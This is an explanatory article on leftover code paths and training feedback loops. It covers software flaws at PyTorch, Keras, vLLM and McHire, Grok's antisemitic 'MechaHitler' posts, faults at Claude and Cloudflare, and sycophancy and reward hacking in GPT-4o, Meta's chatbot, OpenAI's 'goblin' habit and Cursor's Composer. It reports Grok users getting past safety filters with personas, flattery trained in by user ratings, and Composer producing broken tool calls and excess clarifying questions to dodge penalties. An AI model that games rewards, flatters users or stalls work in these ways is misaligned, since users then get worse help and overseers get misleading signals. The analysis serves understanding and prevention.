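This was a leftover login rather than dead code, since the login page and the chat records were both in daily use. The old account alone would have exposed only a test restaurant. A missing permission check in the live system let it reach real applicants' records, and anyone else with a McHire account could have exploited the same flaw. Deleting the old account would have stopped these two researchers but left that more serious flaw in place.

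The chatbot's language abilities played no part. Carroll and Curry tried to manipulate Olivia with unusual instructions, but it seemed restricted to prepared answers.

### Protecting only the current path

In all four cases, developers or administrators strengthened the route they expected people to use, and an older route stayed open without the protection.

| System | Newer protection | What it did not cover | Who could choose the old route |
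|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | `weights_only` | Old tar archives | Whoever made the file |
| Keras | `safe_mode` | `.h5` and `.hdf5` files | Whoever made the file |
| vLLM | V1 engine | Messages between computers under V0 | The operator, or the program's defaults |
| McHire | Stricter password rules | A test account from 2019 or earlier | Anyone who guessed the password |

The last column affects how much a lack of use should reassure an operator. Power Peg, the old trading function at Knight Capital, was harmless until Knight itself set the flag. In PyTorch and Keras, an outsider can start the old loader by supplying the right kind of file. A loader that hasn't run for a year is therefore a good candidate for deletion, but an attack through it is no less likely.

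Whenever someone adds a protection, an operator can check for this pattern by listing every file format the program accepts, every way to log in and every engine it can start, then testing each with the protection on. Three file formats and two loading functions make six combinations to test. A route that can't support the protection should stop with an error, as the person who found the Keras flaw proposed, so that users learn the old route exists.

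This approach can break the work of people with old files, so developers may hesitate to adopt it. They could include an option in the error message to load the file without protection, but users in a hurry might choose it every time. Refusing the old format altogether is safer for files from strangers.

### How scanners treat unused code

Many companies rely on dependency scanners, which compare the version numbers of installed software with a database of known flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) marks every vLLM version from 0.5.2 up to, but not including, 0.10.0 as vulnerable. If a company ran version 0.9.2 with the V1 engine on a single computer, a scanner using that range would report a high-severity flaw that could not affect the company's system. The warning would disappear after an upgrade to 0.10.0, although vLLM's notes for that version do not mention removing the vulnerable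 code.

The databases also disagree about which versions are affected. OSV's main record for the flaw ends at version 0.8.5.post1, even though V0 was still intact in 0.9.2. A scanner that relied on that record could miss a vulnerable cluster running V0. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), an entry from a separate database for Python software, appeared only on 7 July 2026, 14 months after the maintainers announced the flaw. Version numbers are even less help with copied code, because a search for vLLM doesn't find a vLLM file pasted into another program.

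A flaw can have a high severity score even if nobody runs the vulnerable code. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53637 · Pypi · Vllm* (2026) lists unsafe unpickling in another function of vLLM 0.6.0, with a severity of 9.8. The maintainers reply that vLLM does not use the function in the way the report describes. The function is dangerous only if someone else writes a program that exposes this internal code to a network. The entry still has a higher score than the V0 flaw, which affected a setup that vLLM supported.

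Scanners could reduce false alarms by checking settings as well as versions. For vLLM, a scanner would need to check which engine was running and whether it was spread across several computers. Checking settings wouldn't work for PyTorch's old archives, because which loader runs depends on the format of the next file.

Another approach is to monitor the program as it runs. Oligo sells a tool that detects when a program receives a ZeroMQ message and unpickles it, which could identify an operator who was using V0 without knowing it. The tool would detect nothing unusual in a dormant file loader until a malicious file arrived, and would then have only moments to block the attack.

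### Reported flaws and known attacks

Researchers found the flaws in PyTorch, Keras and vLLM, and none of the advisories reports that criminals had used them. Oligo demonstrated attacks on NVIDIA's and Modular's software in tests. Oligo cites ShadowRay, a real campaign in which attackers installed cryptocurrency-mining software, as an example of what intruders could do with a hijacked AI server. It doesn't claim that ShadowRay used the vLLM flaw.

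GitHub places the V0 flaw in the 80th percentile of a system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The flaw ranks above about four in five others, but its probability of exploitation may still be small because attackers never use most published flaws.

Paradox is confident from its records that only the two researchers entered the McHire test account. Krebs on Security (2025) reports a separate incident in June 2025, in which malware on a Paradox developer's device stole hundreds of passwords, including some for accounts connected with other large clients. Paradox replied that few of the passwords still worked, and that most were on the device only because the developer had copied over the contents of an old password manager.

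## 2025: old instructions and untested branches in live AI services

In 2025, routine changes at three companies triggered existing faults in their live services. At xAI, an update brought back old instructions for the chatbot Grok. Engineers at Anthropic removed a workaround that had been hiding a defect. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites, had two outages within three weeks. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from the companies' own published accounts.

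### Old instructions return to Grok

Grok replies to people on the social network X who type "@grok" in a post. Before a language model writes the reply, a program assembles the text the model reads, including posts from the thread and a system prompt (a set of standing instructions). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated part of this program.

According to xAI's account, which a private web page called *groks instructies* reproduces in full, the update unintentionally added 11 deprecated instructions, which xAI no longer intended to use. Most were harmless, such as an instruction to reply in the language of the post. Others told Grok to reflect the post's tone, to reply "just like a human" and not to be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

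On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Members of Congress from both parties complained that it had repeated one antisemitic trope over 100 times in an hour (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). xAI staff noticed bad replies that morning and began to investigate. The company switched the bot off on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

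The old instructions were a dead code path, like Power Peg at Knight Capital, and an unrelated update made them active again. xAI doesn't explain why they were still in the program or how the update triggered them.

### How a thread could feed itself

The instruction to reflect a post's tone created a direct feedback loop. If a user wrote something extreme, Grok's reply could match it, and that reply became part of the thread Grok read the next time someone called on it. The loop didn't require the model to learn anything, just as Tay learned nothing when it repeated users' words in 2016.

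Suppose each user's post is 10 per cent harsher than the Grok reply it answers. If Grok carries over a fifth of the harshness of the post before it, the loop gain is 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.22 and the thread soon calms down. If Grok matches the tone completely, the gain is 1.1 and the thread keeps getting harsher. An instruction merely to match users' tone can therefore let a thread escalate when a bot with a steady tone of its own would have calmed it.

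Most threads were probably too short for this to matter much. At a gain of 1.1, a thread needs more than seven rounds to become twice as harsh. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers 182,707 threads involving Grok from March to early October 2025. The most common length was three turns, though a few ran to about 4,000. In three turns, Grok has little chance to react to its own earlier words, so any extreme tone it picks up comes mainly from users.

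Migliarini and colleagues also found that users could get past Grok's safety filters simply by having it adopt a persona or mirror their tone. This is independent evidence that Grok tended to follow users' tone, but it doesn't show that the old instructions caused the posts of 8 July, because the data span seven months.

### Tracing the fault by removing instructions

To find out which of the 11 instructions mattered, xAI used ablation, which means removing part of a system and observing what changes. It blamed three lines: those about offending people, tone, and replying like a human. It did not publish the results or describe how it set up the tests.

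The simplest arrangement is to remove one instruction at a time, as in the test of the outdoor shop's chatbot prompt. An engineer has the bot answer posts that drew bad replies, first with all 11 instructions and then 11 more times, leaving out a different instruction each time.

Suppose 40 of 200 replies are extreme with all the instructions, 8 of 200 without the tone instruction, and 38 of 200 without the language instruction. With samples this size, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two versions by about 4 percentage points. Removing the tone instruction lowered the rate by 16 points, far more than chance would explain. The 1-point drop from removing the language instruction could easily be due to chance.

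As with the shop's old and new product numbers, overlapping instructions can hide each other's effects. If the tone line and the "just like a human" line each produce extreme replies without the other, removing either one changes little. The engineer can catch this by adding each instruction alone to a clean prompt, but that would miss lines that do harm only in combination. Testing every pair takes 55 versions, and testing every combination takes 2¹¹ = 2,048, or about 410,000 replies at 200 replies per version.

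Ablation also can't test a cause that the engineer leaves unchanged in every version. In Grok's case, there was at least one other possible cause.

### Other explanations for Grok's posts

Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) attributed the behaviour to a different instruction. The weekend before the incident, xAI had added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. It removed the line on 8 July, the day it switched off the bot.

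xAI's account does not mention the weekend line. Both it and the old instructions were in use for at least part of the 16 hours, so the timing can't separate their effects. A test could do so by comparing four versions of the bot: with both, with neither, and with each alone.

Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, doubted that any single line in a system prompt could explain the posts and thought a change in training was more likely. He spoke to Engadget for *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* before xAI published its full account. xAI then attributed the posts to a cause independent of the language model. It also wrote that no other service using its models was affected, which would count against a training problem, although that sentence may refer only to the shutdown.

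Elon Musk, who runs xAI, blamed manipulation and said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Critics objected that Grok had also produced such content unprompted, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that it did in some cases. The historian Angus Johnston called the explanations from xAI and Musk "easily falsified", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*.

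Unprompted posts are strong evidence against Musk's explanation, since there was no prompt to comply with. They are weaker evidence against xAI's explanation. Mirroring can't explain an antisemitic reply in a thread with no extremist content, but the instruction not to fear offending people might, because it applied to every thread.

The timing of the posts would be a better test, because the update can't have caused anything Grok wrote before 11 p.m. on 7 July. The letter from Congress places the antisemitic threads in the days after 4 July, when Musk announced an improved Grok, but gives no times. The lawmakers who wrote it asked xAI whether tests before release had shown any warning signs. Nobody appears to have published an independent check of xAI's account.

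### What xAI's tests examined

xAI tests a new model alone, then connects it to the bot and tests the whole system, including the bot's system prompt, against the kinds of people who use X. Testers also try to provoke bad behaviour.

A new model triggers these tests, but the 7 July update changed the program around the model. xAI says in general terms that it tests changes to the bot before releasing them. It doesn't say whether it tested this update, or whether the old instructions were active during any test.

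A much simpler check could have caught the fault without anyone judging a reply. The program could assemble the model's input for a few saved posts before and after each update and compare the results. The comparison would have shown 11 extra lines after an update that should not have changed the instructions.

xAI had put Grok's prompts online in May 2025, after it blamed an "unauthorized modification" for the bot's posts about "white genocide" in South Africa. Outsiders could therefore see that the weekend line had been deleted, but a published prompt doesn't show text that another part of the program adds afterwards.

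After the July incident, xAI deleted the old instructions and tested the bot on simulated copies of the threads that had gone wrong. It also says it added monitoring and new pre-release checks, but it doesn't describe them.

### The posts outlived the code

What Grok had written under the instructions persisted after they were deleted. The name "MechaHitler" had become a meme, and users soon found that a newer version, Grok 4, could adopt it. Grok 4 had no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the web and found the meme. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation from 15 July, a week after the original posts.

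This was a feedback loop, and apparently a hidden one. It ran from the bot's posts through users to the web, then through a search tool into another Grok product. It didn't involve retraining, and removing the code that started it made no difference.

xAI changed Grok 4's prompt so that it would not search the web for its own identity or trust what other people wrote about it. That cuts the loop for questions about Grok itself. It wouldn't help if someone asked about another subject and the search turned up one of Grok's old posts.

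### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Anthropic had a slower and less conspicuous problem in August 2025. Early that month, users began to complain that its model Claude was giving worse answers. The company opened an investigation in late August and found three faults in the systems that run Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them.

| Fault | Began | Versions of Claude | Share of requests | Main fix or rollback |
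|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | 4 September |
| Stray characters in answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not given | 2 September |
| Compiler defect | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not given | 4 and 12 September |

The wrong servers in the first row were ones Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic sent many more short requests to them. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one request misrouted.

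Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had bad service for a long time while others noticed nothing, and users' reports seemed to contradict each other.

The stray characters came from a configuration error. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer.

### The workaround that hid a second defect

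Of the three, the compiler defect is most like the problem of dead code, because it surfaced when engineers deleted something they thought they no longer needed.

Claude writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, then picks at random from the likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its program sometimes dropped the most probable token. If the text so far is "a good rain jacket keeps you" and "dry" has a 90 per cent probability, dropping "dry" leaves only words that Claude should rarely choose. Anthropic added a workaround.

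In August 2025, engineers found the cause. Parts of the calculation used different levels of numerical precision, so they could rank different tokens as the most probable. The engineers rewrote the code to fix this and removed the workaround.

But the workaround had also been hiding a defect that affected another step, a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This method returned completely wrong results with some settings and some numbers of simultaneous requests. The defect was in the compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's program into instructions for Google's AI chips.

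Removing the workaround was reasonable, since the engineers had fixed the problem it addressed. A usage count would not have warned them, and a note of its original purpose would have made the deletion look safe. It might have helped to release the rewrite first and remove the workaround a week later. Any trouble caused by the removal would then have begun just after it, and the engineers would have known where to look.

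They could also have checked that the shortlist of tokens always contained the most probable one. Even that check might have missed the defect, which appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, including whether debugging tools were running.

Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method. It had used the risky approximate method for speed, but discovered during the investigation that the exact one was no longer much slower.

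### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic tests changes on benchmarks and releases them to a small group of users first. It says these checks failed partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer can still end up correct. It also cites noisy evaluations and privacy rules that limited which conversations engineers could read, which made it harder to reproduce the problems users described.

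The problem was also hard to detect because it affected a small share of requests. Suppose a working server answers 80 per cent of test questions correctly and a wrong one answers 60 per cent. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong server, the overall score falls by 0.16 points. A test with 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice the change. In the worst hour, when 16 per cent of requests were misrouted, the score would fall by 3.2 points, and a test run during that hour might detect it.

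Testing each group of servers separately is far more sensitive. With 200 questions for each group, the difference of 20 points would be over four times its standard error. This works only if the engineers think to compare the two groups and the test requests go to the same servers as users' requests. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, partly to catch routing errors like this one.

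Engineers struggled to link the complaints to a cause. Negative reports rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change because it was so routine. Anthropic was still adding Opus 3 to the list of affected models on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), as late as 12 September.

### A file with too many features

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with a file that one of its machine-learning models uses. The model scores every request to customers' websites by how likely it is to come from a bot. The file lists the features, or traits of a request, that the model uses. A database query rebuilds the file every five minutes so that the model can keep up with new bots, and Cloudflare sends each new version to all its servers.

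At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database. The query did not specify which part of the database to read, which had not mattered while it had access to only one. The change gave it access to a second part, so it returned duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025).

The program that read the file had room for 200 features, over three times the 60 or so in use, but the new file exceeded that limit. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, and doesn't explain how the file exceeded 200.

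The program checked the limit correctly, but its developers had not given it a safe way to handle a file that failed the check. On servers with the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software, the program crashed and visitors saw an error page. The older version kept running and gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have blocked many real visitors.

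An automated test detected the errors at 11:31, three minutes after they first reached customers. *Cloudflare outage analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, a firm that monitors internet services from outside, also puts the start at about 11:30. But Cloudflare's staff weren't confident that the feature file was the trigger until 13:37.

Engineers were misled because the service kept recovering. The new permissions were reaching the database gradually, so each run of the query could produce either a good file or a bad one, and the intermittent failures looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, then went down by coincidence, and some staff suspected that an attacker was targeting both the service and the page. Engineers restored an older file, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30.

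### An emergency switch on a new kind of rule

The second outage, on 5 December, did not involve a machine-learning model. Cloudflare was changing its systems to protect customers from a newly published security hole in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so engineers turned the tool off with a killswitch that can disable a rule within seconds. They had used the killswitch many times before and followed the standard procedure.

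Cloudflare's rules can block a request, log it or skip other checks. A rule can also "execute" another set of rules, and nobody had ever used the killswitch on a rule of that kind. A simplified sketch shows the fault:

```
if not switched_off(rule):
    rule.output = run_other_rules(rule)
if rule.action == "execute":
    save(rule.output)
```

With the rule switched off, the program correctly skips the other rules, so `rule.output` does not exist. The last line tries to save it anyway and fails. Cloudflare (2025) says this error had gone undetected for many years.

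The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for 28 per cent of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves. Only customers who were on the older traffic software and used a particular set of firewall rules were affected. Cloudflare had already rewritten this code in another programming language for the newer version, where the error did not occur.

A short test would have found the fault, since four kinds of action, each with the killswitch on or off, make only eight combinations. The team may have thought such a test unnecessary because they had used the killswitch before, but only on other kinds of rule.

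### Cloudflare's repairs in 2026

Both changes reached Cloudflare's whole network almost at once. The company released new software in stages but sent settings and data files everywhere within seconds. After the November outage, it planned to release these gradually too, but it had not finished that work by 5 December.

Cloudflare (2026) reported in May that the work was complete. Settings and data files now usually go to a small share of traffic first, and the system reverses a change if errors rise. If a server receives a file it can't read, it keeps using the previous one. Staff have also written coding rules that an AI reviewer applies to every change. One rule forbids the shortcut that crashed the newer software in November.

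Cloudflare says these measures would have prevented both outages. That is plausible for the staged releases, since both changes caused errors immediately. The coding rules were written after the outages to cover the same faults, so it is less surprising that they would have caught those faults.

Keeping the previous file creates a new way to fail unnoticed. If every new file were unreadable for a month, visitors would see no errors, but the model would still be using a file designed to detect last month's bots. An operator who uses this fallback also needs an alarm that goes off when the file is too old.

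### What raised the alarm

| Incident | What first showed the problem | How quickly | Time until the main fix or shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Staff saw bad replies; xAI doesn't say what alerted them | The next morning | 16 hours |
| Claude | Complaints from users | Within days, but the investigation began weeks later | 30 days for the routing fault |
| Cloudflare, November | Automated test | 3 minutes after the first errors | About 3 hours |
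| Cloudflare, December | Automated alerts | 3 minutes | 25 minutes |

Cloudflare's monitors detected problems quickly because its servers returned error codes, which a program can count. Grok and Claude kept producing fluent text, and a hateful or careless answer would count as a success in a monitor that only tracks errors. Cloudflare's older traffic software also failed without an error in November, when it returned bot scores of zero. A chart of the scores would have shown the drop at once.

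A similar chart is possible for text. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a monitor that sends a chatbot the same questions at different times. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compares the average of the new answers with that of the old ones. To check whether the difference is due to chance, it shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often a difference at least as large appears.

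The researchers tested the monitor on Grok 4 by changing the model's system prompt themselves. It detected all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in 13 comparisons where the prompt had stayed the same. Outsiders could run the monitor too, because it doesn't need access to the model's internals.

A monitor using only the researchers' questions might still have missed part of the July fault. They covered politics, religion and society in general terms, but xAI says Grok went wrong partly by copying the thread it was replying to. A monitor for Grok would also have to test it on saved hostile threads.

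Frequent checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. The researchers accepted a 5 per cent chance of one in each comparison. An operator who ran a comparison every hour at that level would have a 71 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a day. Lowering the chance to 0.2 per cent per comparison would reduce the daily chance to about 5 per cent, but the monitor would then need more answers each hour to detect a small change.

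## 2025 to 2026: feedback loops in the training of language models

xAI could remove Grok's old instructions by deleting 11 lines of text. When a language model picks up a habit in training, there are no such lines to delete. The habit lies somewhere in the billions of numbers that make up the model, and answers that show it may already be in the next model's training data. In 2025 and 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a code editor, all reported faults in how they trained or scored their models. Meta ran an experiment that measured how such a fault begins.

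### Two routes back into training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. The company starts with a model that has learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to many prompts, and one or more reward signals score them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

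A reward signal can come from a program that checks something definite, such as whether the code in an answer runs. For qualities that are harder to check, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like.

A model's answers can affect later training in two ways. Users rate the answers, and developers turn the ratings into a reward signal. Developers may also reuse high-scoring answers as fine-tuning examples.

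A reward model's scores are only estimates, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains why their errors can matter more than their average size suggests. Although the scores may be accurate for most answers, training favours the highest-scoring answers, which include those that the reward model overrates. The language model can then get high scores without doing what its developers wanted, which is called reward hacking.

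Suppose the outdoor shop trains its chatbot by generating four answers to each question and keeping the one its reward model scores highest. One answer in 100 ends with "Happy trails!", and the reward model happens to score that ending slightly higher. If the four answers are otherwise equally good, the shop keeps one with the phrase whenever any of the four contains it, which is for 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 per cent, of questions. If the chatbot learns to use the phrase as often as the kept answers do, the phrase's share of the kept answers rises to 15 per cent in the next round and 47 per cent in the one after that.

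Real answers differ in quality, so the phrase would seldom decide which one is chosen. If it decided the choice for only one question in ten, its share would still rise from 1 to about 1.3 per cent in the first round. The loop gain is about 1.3 while the phrase is rare, so its use keeps growing even though every vote is honest.

### User ratings and GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which OpenAI calls sycophancy.

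The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. In its second, from 2 May, OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift.

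Each change had looked beneficial by itself. As an illustration, suppose the combined reward gives a frank answer 0.4 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.15 points in favour of the flattering answer. Any one change leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.25 points, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05, and reinforcement learning starts to favour it.

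OpenAI also tested the combined update offline, without live users. The results generally looked good, but none of its release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, though they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

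The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI's trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the new reward signal used the same kind of data. If users tend to approve of flattery, a model trained to win their approval will flatter them and also do well in the trial. The testers' unease did not depend on users' ratings, so it deserved more weight than a few opinions normally would.

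By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model's behavior was a problem. The company changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't say whether it later trained any model on the ratings that users gave the flattering version.

Neither account measures how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update changed several things at once, so its overall effect doesn't show which of them mattered. Finding out would require training versions of the model that differ only in the weight given to users' feedback.

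### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues made that comparison at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Users of Meta's chatbot can mark an answer with a heart, and about one answer in 1,000 receives one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart, using a million answers, a tenth of which had received one.

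They then trained three versions of a language model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the predicted hearts. As in the shop example, training kept the best of four answers, but it also penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They randomly assigned live users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

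| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Answers containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

These rates correspond to about 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 hearts per million answers. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from under 1 per cent to nearly 19 per cent. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent although one user may send many. The evidence for the larger increase is much stronger. The helpfulness scores come from another reward model, so they don't directly show how much less useful the answers became.

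Goodbyes increased because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

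The goodbyes can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. The share of answers with a "bye" rose by 2 percentage points, so even if each added "bye" doubled an answer's chance of a heart, the total would have risen by about 2 per cent instead of the actual 28. Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone, the most visible change the researchers found. Cheerfulness is harder to classify as a fault, because it may simply please people or it may be a milder form of GPT-4o's flattery.

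Han and colleagues also suggest using the heart predictions to screen new models before release, alongside other tests. Across ten earlier models, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the hearts users gave. But Meta had not trained those models directly on the predictions. A model trained to score well on the predictions may exploit their errors, so they would no longer be an independent check.

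The experiment covered only one cycle of the loop. If Meta trained a new reward model on reactions to the more cheerful version, the loop could weaken because users had tired of the cheerfulness and given it fewer hearts, or strengthen because they had come to expect it.

### How the goblins multiplied

OpenAI took longer to trace a much odder habit, ChatGPT's increased use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin". According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained in November 2025 that the newly released GPT-5.1 was too familiar. When the company looked for verbal habits, a safety researcher who had seen several "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent after the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

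The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again in March 2026. At the time, ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added instructions to the system prompt telling the model to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as those without the personality.

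The Nerdy instructions could account for some of this, but they did not mention goblins. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and some not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with either word in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

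OpenAI describes the resulting loop in five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses that word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of these answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. A model trained on the examples uses the word even more readily.

The fourth step can spread the habit beyond the personality in which it began. If developers train the next model on an answer without the Nerdy instructions that prompted it, that model learns to mention goblins in ordinary conversation. This is the opposite of model collapse, because the reward made a rare word common.

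### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but found that creature words increased by nearly the same proportion during training in answers without those instructions. The rates themselves could still have been very different. For example, if mentions rose from 100 to 300 per 10,000 Nerdy answers, the same proportional rise in other answers might have been from 1 to 3 per 10,000.

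OpenAI measured the word counts and reward scores, and infers from them that the habit spread from Nerdy training to other conversations. It writes only that the evidence "suggests" this. The parallel growth fits that explanation, but also fits another reward that favoured creature words with or without the Nerdy instructions. Training two copies of the model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, would distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

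The cause of the high scores is also uncertain. Answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness rather than the goblins. The company could check by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answer and scoring both versions.

The comparison also doesn't show how the habit spread. Reinforcement learning changes numbers that the model uses for every prompt, so training with the Nerdy instructions could have affected other answers immediately. The habit could also have spread through the reused examples. OpenAI found many creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, which shows that this was possible but not how much the examples contributed.

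OpenAI accepts that the habit may also be older than GPT-5.1, and Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that some users had noticed it for at least a year. OpenAI doesn't say when it introduced the Nerdy reward. The reward could have amplified an existing habit, since reinforcement learning can only reinforce words that the model sometimes produces.

### Why removing the personality was not enough

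OpenAI removed the Nerdy personality from ChatGPT in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4's use of creature words fell. GPT-5.5 never had the personality as an option, yet OpenAI measured another increase in creature words over GPT-5.4. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause.

In ordinary software, deleting the Nerdy instructions and every line that referred to them would have removed the feature. But training had already changed the model's weights, and some of its answers had become training data. GPT-5.5 did not offer Nerdy as an option, so a count of how often its users chose it would have been zero.

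Suppose reinforcement learning with a faulty reward triples the extra mentions of a word, and half of the next model's fine-tuning examples come from the previous model. The gain from one model to the next is then 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the excess grows by half with each model. If the developers remove the reward but keep using the previous model's answers, the gain falls to 0.5. An excess of 80 mentions per 10,000 answers would shrink to 40 in the next model, 20 in the one after and 10 in the third. If the developers also filtered the extra mentions out of the examples, the excess would stop spreading by this route immediately, provided that the filter caught every case.

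OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. Choosing the words took some judgement. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A word filter would also miss any creature that nobody thought to list.

GPT-5.5 may not have picked up the habit only from old answers. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward was still active during that model's training. If it was, a reward built for one feature remained in use after that feature ended, much as Power Peg stayed on Knight Capital's servers after Knight stopped using it.

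OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt for GPT-5.5 as a workaround. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it as telling the model to "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless clearly relevant. Gizmodo found that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. It could itself become a leftover if a later model loses the habit and nobody deletes it. It also makes the habit harder to measure, because a low count of goblins in Codex could now mean either that the model has changed or that it is following the prompt. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, which would make it possible to test the model alone.

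### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

OpenAI's loop took months to pass from one model to the next, but Cursor's can take five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains Composer, a model that writes and edits code. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, converts their responses into rewards and updates the model. If the new version passes a set of tests, Cursor releases it and repeats the process.

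Composer can call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the model had written an invalid tool call. On tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer learned to produce invalid calls, because these never received a negative reward.

Discarding examples that contain broken calls can make those calls more common. Suppose that on a very hard task the model gives a wrong answer 90 per cent of the time and makes a broken call 10 per cent of the time. Training penalises the wrong answers until they fall to 45 per cent. Because the probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, the broken calls rise to 55 per cent, although no reward encouraged them. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as negative examples.

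The second fault was that Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. This worked because part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits, and code it didn't write could not lower its score. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward didn't penalize asking too often, and the share of responses with edits fell. Jackson and colleagues write that they "caught this through monitoring" and changed the reward. They don't explain how they noticed the broken calls or how long either fault lasted.

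Small changes add up quickly when a cycle lasts five hours, because a week contains about 34 cycles. If every new version edited code 1 per cent less often than the one before, the editing rate would fall by 29 per cent in a week. As with the outdoor shop's slow loops, only a comparison with a much older version would show the trend clearly.

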